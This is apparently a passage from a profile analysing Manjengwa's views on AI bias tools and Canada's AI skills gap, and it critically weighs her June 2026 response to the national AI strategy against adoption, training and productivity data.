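Bias in face recognition, which the course used as a teaching example, has shrunk under good conditions. Science News reports that error rates have fallen by more than 90 percent since 2018, and that the best systems now approach 99.9 percent accuracy across skin tones, ages and genders. Much of the debate has moved to privacy and to whether such accurate systems should track people at all.

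Generative AI has made bias in text harder to address. *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier researchers mostly treated bias as a sentence classification problem, but a chatbot's answers are open-ended and depend on the prompt and what the chatbot is used for. Many firms also now rent a large model that they can't retrain, so they have to test and correct its output.

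The Institute released UnBias-Plus, a tool for that job, on June 30, 2026. It follows two earlier tools. Vector Institute's *Neutralizing Bias in AI* introduced UnBIAS, which works on text, and *FairSense* (Raza, Coatsworth and colleagues, 2025) extended bias detection to images with FairSense-AI. Manjengwa had left Vector years before UnBias-Plus was released, and there is no sign that she was involved in it.

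A user pastes in a text, and a language model trained to find biased phrases picks them out. For each phrase, it gives the type of bias, a severity rating, an explanation and a neutral replacement. It then rewrites the whole text. In an example from the Vector Institute (2026), the note "noncompliant patient refused medication" might become "patient declined medication".

Radwan and colleagues tested two versions on 350 samples of news writing, half of them biased, and used another language model to score most of the results. The larger version removed about 61 percent of the bias and the smaller one about 58 percent. The smaller one caught more of the biased words, 85 percent compared with 71 percent, but was worse at leaving neutral text alone. The results are useful as a first draft for an editor to check, which is how the developers recommend using the tool. There is also no purely technical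 standard for judging the rewrites. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that rewriting tools can themselves be biased and that choosing what to rewrite is a value judgment.

The Institute also recommends the tool for clinical notes, insurance letters and promotion cases, although the published test used only news and the Vector Institute's *FAQ* says the tool works best on journalism. It supports only English. The Institute describes the code as free and open-source, but its licence is unclear. Radwan and colleagues list a licence for academic bodies, sponsors and partners of Vector, while PyPI's *unbias-plus*, the download page for a slightly earlier version, gives the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A small firm would need to check which one applies before building on the code, though anyone can use the browser version.

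A company with Armilla's question could use UnBias-Plus to find loaded wording in its promotion files. To learn whether it promotes men and women fairly, it would still have to count both groups and decide which employees to compare.

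## Her account of Canada's AI skills gap, 2021 to 2026

The bias course was for data scientists, and most of Manjengwa's public comments while she was at Vector also concerned people who build AI or use it at work. By June 2026 she was arguing that the whole country, from schoolchildren to seniors, needed to be taught about AI. Her idea of the AI skills gap, the difference between the AI skills that employers and citizens need and those they have, had widened to include almost everyone.

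### From firms to the whole population

In her 2021 statement about small firms, Manjengwa said a company could lose trust by selling a biased product. In March 2022, when the startup hub DMZ named her one of its 46 women of the year, she talked about who builds the technology. Gormely quotes her as saying, "Increasing participation of women expands our solution space". This is an argument about results as well as fairness, since people with different experiences may notice different problems. She didn't offer evidence for it in her short comment on the award.

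In late 2023 she told Edugist that students must have access to AI "because this is what we use on the job", and that she used it herself to write code and to generate text and images. She also said that "everything starts with leadership", and that a government should choose a problem, such as jobs or climate change, and then ask companies to help solve it. She was speaking mainly about Africa, but she later asked the Canadian government for something similar.

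While at ChainML, she explained to Edward Greenspon, the host of a Public Policy Forum podcast, how AI works, what challenges it presents and why people shouldn't fear it. In January 2026, Mila listed her on a conference panel about protecting young people from harms such as chatbots' effects on mental health while preparing them for a world full of AI.

### The June 2026 essay

The Government of Canada released *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, usually called AI for All, on June 4, 2026. It is a plan to make AI safer and more trusted, get far more businesses to use it, and reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology. Eight days later the Public Policy Forum, where Manjengwa is a fellow, published her response, *Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy* (2026). She welcomes the plan but thinks it is too weak on safety, teaching and measurement. She concludes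 that "it starts with education", whether the worry is safety, literacy or jobs.

She mainly compares AI to electricity. Society once had to teach people how electricity works, how to use it safely and what it made possible. She wants Canada to "socialize" AI in the same way, until children can use it as easily and safely as a light switch.

The comparison with electricity conveys the scale of the job, but it doesn't clearly favour education. Most people who use a light switch couldn't explain the wiring, and building codes and inspectors largely keep them safe. The economic benefits also took more than teaching. In *From Hype to Output*, a paper for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, Wyonch (2026) notes that electricity dates from the 1880s but didn't transform manufacturing until the 1920s, when companies had redesigned their factories around electric motors.

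Manjengwa divides the population into six groups and wants dated targets for each. The table compares her proposals with the closest commitments in AI for All.

| Group | What Manjengwa wants | What the government promises |
|---|---|---|
| Schools and their communities | Early literacy, routes into machine learning and cybersecurity, support for educators | Training for more than 3,000 educators; $30 million for free digital skills training |
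| Colleges, universities and trades | AI in every discipline, not only computer science | AI literacy content for 1 million students; AI agents for all post-secondary students |
| Public sector professionals | Structured productivity training | A fellowship to recruit technical staff |
| Private sector professionals | Programs for each sector, especially for SMEs | A review of mid-career training; alliances in six sectors to identify skills gaps |
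| Indigenous, Black and racialized people, people with disabilities, newcomers, rural and Northern communities | Programs designed with these communities, not for them | Support for Indigenous-led AI projects; literacy programs through libraries, especially in remote regions |
| General public, including seniors | An understanding of AI's opportunities and risks | Free entry-level training for everyone |

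Only the first two groups have a target for the number of people to reach, and neither target has a deadline. The government did set dates for its goals on business adoption (2034) and new jobs (2031), so Manjengwa's complaint is fair. But the only target she proposes is a larger number of teachers, and she doesn't estimate what her programs would cost.

Teaching Canada's entire labour force of more than 22 million could be very expensive. The Government of Canada put $9 million into a program that will train nearly 5,000 energy workers, or about $1,800 each. At that price, teaching everyone would cost about $40 billion, roughly 17 times what Manjengwa gives as the cost of the whole strategy. Online literacy courses are much cheaper than job training but teach less, so someone would have to decide which groups get which.

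The government has since begun part of this work. HCAMag's *Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* reports that the government is running the initiative with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), the third national institute alongside Vector and Mila. One stream serves workers and job seekers through the government's Job Bank.

### Three thousand teachers

Manjengwa is most specific about schools. Canada has more than 420,000 educators in public elementary and secondary schools, so training 3,000 would reach about 0.7 percent of them. She writes that the figure of 3,000 "reads like an error" to people in the field and needs another zero.

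She assumes that each trained teacher reaches 30 students a year, so 3,000 teachers would reach 90,000 students a year and 30,000 teachers would reach 900,000. Her assumption of 30 students may be a little low. According to the Government of Canada, Amii has reached over 1,000 teachers and, through them, more than 60,000 students. At 60 students per teacher, 3,000 teachers would reach 180,000, though Amii's total may cover several years.

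Manjengwa also assumes that teachers will pass on what they have learned for the rest of their careers. This is a reasonable assumption for arithmetic, but a teacher who took an AI course in 2022 would have learned little about the chatbots students now use. The training would need regular updates, which neither she nor the government includes in the numbers.

She also compares the national target with the work of Digital Moment, a Canadian charity that she says has already trained more than 34,000 educators, over 11 times the target. If she is right, Canada can clearly train more educators than the target requires. But the charity's figure covers "digital skills and AI", so some of those teachers may have learned mostly coding, and a short workshop may count the same as a long course.

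She also leaves out the $30 million for CanCode, a federal program that pays non-profits to teach digital skills, including AI, to students and their educators. The government doesn't say how many educators this will train, but CanCode and other programs would have to train 39,000 more to bring the total to even a tenth of the profession.

### Safety and public money

Manjengwa puts safety first in the essay. She points out that the government is giving the Canadian AI Safety Institute $50 million out of more than $2.3 billion, or about 2 percent. She argues that companies have reasons to pay for data centres, startups and "even training", but safety is a public good that only government may be willing to fund. She adds that nothing else in the plan will matter if people lose control of AI agents with access to critical infrastructure.

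AI for All gives the $50 million figure but not the total. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) puts the spending at more than $2 billion, which is consistent with her figure. However, the 2 percent covers only the safety institute, and the strategy also promises a certification program for trustworthy AI, work on standards and support for research into safer models, without giving amounts. Manjengwa's comparison with Britain has a similar weakness, because Britain launched its institute with the equivalent of about $170 million, while Canada's $50 million is for expanding one that already exists.

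She then asks what Canada gets back for its money, and proposes that every bid for public AI funds explain how the applicant will support AI skills and inclusion, how the work may affect jobs, and what could reduce the harm. At the least, this would give the government useful data. Applicants would have a reason to promise many trainees and few layoffs, so their answers would be much more useful if someone checked them a few years later. Manjengwa seems to agree, since she wants "measurement, consequences and reallocation when needed", even if that means taking money from friends.

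This could include her own employer, Mila. According to a note above the essay, the strategy funds Mila, and the standards she calls for apply to her own work. The government plans to use all three national institutes to teach AI literacy, so Mila could gain from a larger education budget. That is a reason to check her figures, which mostly hold up. But her demand for measurement could cost the institutes money, and Vector's participation totals from her years there would not have met it.

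### From 12 percent to 60

Manjengwa accepts the government's aim of raising the share of businesses that use AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, but warns that a fivefold increase will also affect jobs. The 12 percent figure was already out of date when her essay appeared. A day earlier, Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reported that 19.2 percent of businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous 12 months, up from 12.2 percent in 2025 and 6.1 percent in 2024.

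The target therefore requires adoption to triple, which means rising about 5 percentage points a year. Adoption rose by 6 and 7 points in the last two years, faster than needed, but later gains will probably be harder. In the same survey, 40.0 percent of businesses said AI wasn't relevant to them. To reach the target, either almost all of the remaining 60 percent must adopt AI or some of the 40 percent must change their minds.

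Wyonch cites projections that 32 to 62 percent of Canadian firms will adopt AI within ten years, which puts the government's target near the top of the range. But the projections seem to count only firms that use AI intensively in their core business, which is a stricter test. Wyonch also saw signs in 2025 data that adoption was slowing, but the new survey shows it has since sped up.

Manjengwa wants regular public reports on what AI does to productivity, wages and employment. Statistics Canada had already begun part of this work through TechStat, a new program that will publish business figures from 2027. It replaces a survey that, according to Wyonch, was due to end in August 2026. If the new questions differ from the old ones, it will be hard to say how much of any rise from 12 percent is real. Manjengwa also points to a British institute that has agreements to get data directly from AI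 developers. Such data could show changes sooner than a survey.

Manjengwa writes that Canadians could lose 10,000 jobs or 10 million to AI in the next year. The higher number is nearly half the labour force, and the range is too wide to plan for. Early evidence was closer to the low end. Wyonch reports that 89.4 percent of firms using AI in 2025 saw no change in employment as a result. Manjengwa wants funding for recognized qualifications that would move displaced workers into care, the skilled trades and other fields that are short of people, which would be useful even if few lost their jobs to AI.

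She would also help food banks, settlement agencies and employment services adopt AI before more people need their services. She says the strategy mentions non-profits mostly as hosts for youth placements. This is a little unfair, because the strategy also promises non-profits practical help with adopting AI and support for using open-source AI.

### Do firms need teaching?

Wyonch found that 78.1 percent of businesses with no plans to use AI said it wasn't relevant to their products or services. Lack of knowledge was also a common reason, but far fewer businesses gave it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that education comes first, because lack of knowledge should then be what holds firms back.

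The Government of Canada uses the same figure but says these firms don't see how AI would benefit what they sell, which it calls "a translation problem". Manjengwa, who has long called herself a translator, would probably agree. Her essay doesn't discuss these firms, but she told Edugist that "people need to learn before they can leverage data", and a manager who has never had AI explained can't easily judge whether it is relevant.

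The government's wording assumes firms that call AI irrelevant are mistaken. A roofer who says this may not know that AI can draft estimates, or may know but write only three a week. Statistics Canada found that 41.4 percent of businesses with one to four employees called AI irrelevant, compared with 21.3 percent of those with 100 or more. Larger firms may understand AI better, but they also have more data and paperwork for it to process. A better test would be to give some of the doubtful firms a short course and count how many then found a use for AI.

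Firms can also adopt AI without training their employees. Only 32.0 percent of the businesses that used it had given existing employees AI-related training, and among the smallest firms the figure was 24.0 percent. Training may still affect how well the work goes, and Manjengwa's case is stronger on this point. Diversity Institute's *Bridging the AI Gap in Canadian SMEs* reports that nearly half of employees who used AI tools at work had received no training, and that fewer than one in ten SMEs had access to formal AI training. Untrained employees may not know when to check an answer or which customer records they shouldn't paste into a chatbot.

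Older research also supports broad teaching over training more specialists. The Vector Institute's *Canadian AI job market shifting, favouring specialized, in-demand skills* (2024) summarizes a report by the Conference Board of Canada, a research organization. Demand for core AI skills such as machine learning rose 37 percent from 2018 to 2023, while demand for supporting skills such as software development and cloud computing fell 46.4 percent. Canada had plenty of AI talent, although startups struggled to hire senior specialists. Large organizations in health, retail and transport complained about costs and decision-makers who didn't understand AI.

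That data ends in 2023, before AI agents were common, so it is weak evidence of which technical skills employers want now. The problem with decision-makers is the one Manjengwa's sector programs could address. BHER's *Understanding AI Workforce Skills Needs*, based partly on interviews with 21 employers, similarly found that employers wanted a mix of technical and human skills rather than an entirely new set.

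### Skills or investment?

Canada wants more AI largely because its workers produce less per hour than American workers. Hemmadi (2025), in *AI can't solve Canada's productivity crisis if businesses won't invest*, reports an estimate that skills shortages accounted for only about 7 percent of the productivity gap with the United States between 2018 and 2023. Canadian companies also invested 55 cents in new capital per worker for every dollar American companies spent.

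The figures make it unlikely that courses alone would close much of the gap. Someone who learns to use an AI inspection system, for example, can't do much with that knowledge if the factory never buys one. But the 7 percent isn't an estimate of what AI education could achieve, because the shortages were mainly in health care, trades and technical occupations, and a worker with AI skills might also get more out of new equipment.

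Companies that do well with AI tend to pay for both. Hemmadi writes that the insurer Manulife gave every employee an AI assistant and built 70 other applications for particular tasks. It also runs sessions where specialists help teams find work the assistant could do. The parts maker Magna planned about US$1.5 billion in capital spending for 2025 and sometimes sets up college programs to teach its workers specific skills.

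Small firms often can't afford either. Workers say they lack the time and money to train, and a federal tax credit for training was expected to cost $290 million in 2025, about half of what Ottawa had set aside. More courses won't help people who can't take time off to attend them. This also complicates Manjengwa's remark that there is money in training, because companies can profit much more easily from selling courses to Manulife than from teaching a five-person firm or an unemployed worker. Her case for public education depends on that difference, which she doesn't spell out.

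### Knowledge or safeguards?

The Government of Canada treats low AI literacy and low trust as the main obstacles to AI use. It cites a survey of 47 countries in which Canada ranked 44th for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust. The two may be connected, but two rankings for one country can't show that teaching people about AI would make them trust it. People who learn more about AI's failures might reasonably trust it less. Canadians also don't seem to need much trust to start using AI, since Wyonch finds that they are among the world's heaviest users of chatbots per capita.

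Writing in Policy Options in August 2026, Mia Travers-Hayward, an analyst at the Canadian Teachers' Federation, argued that people distrust AI because they experience its harms without enough safeguards or a share of the benefits. Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026) summarizes a related objection from Cynthia Khoo, one of its senior fellows, that the government pays too little attention to regulation and human rights and leaves individuals to protect themselves. A course can teach someone that a hiring system may be biased, but it doesn't give them a way to appeal a rejection.

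This objection is a good one to the government's reasoning but a weaker one to Manjengwa's. She writes that Canada doesn't govern aviation or health care with "optional principles and performative checklists", and she wants regulation and accountability for AI too. She suggests that Canada build on the European Union's rules instead of starting again. Her 2021 comment on trust also blamed the product rather than the public's understanding of it.

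Manjengwa and Travers-Hayward disagree more about schools. Both think 3,000 educators is far too few, but Travers-Hayward wants to slow the use of AI in classrooms because students who rely on a chatbot may not learn to think for themselves. Travers-Hayward cites a federation survey of more than 6,200 teachers, many of whom raised concerns about AI's effects on learning. The survey shows that teachers are worried but doesn't measure how much students have lost, and the federation speaks for people whose work AI may change. Still, Manjengwa's essay doesn't address the risk, and a teacher using the government's new AI learning kits would need to know when students shouldn't use a chatbot.
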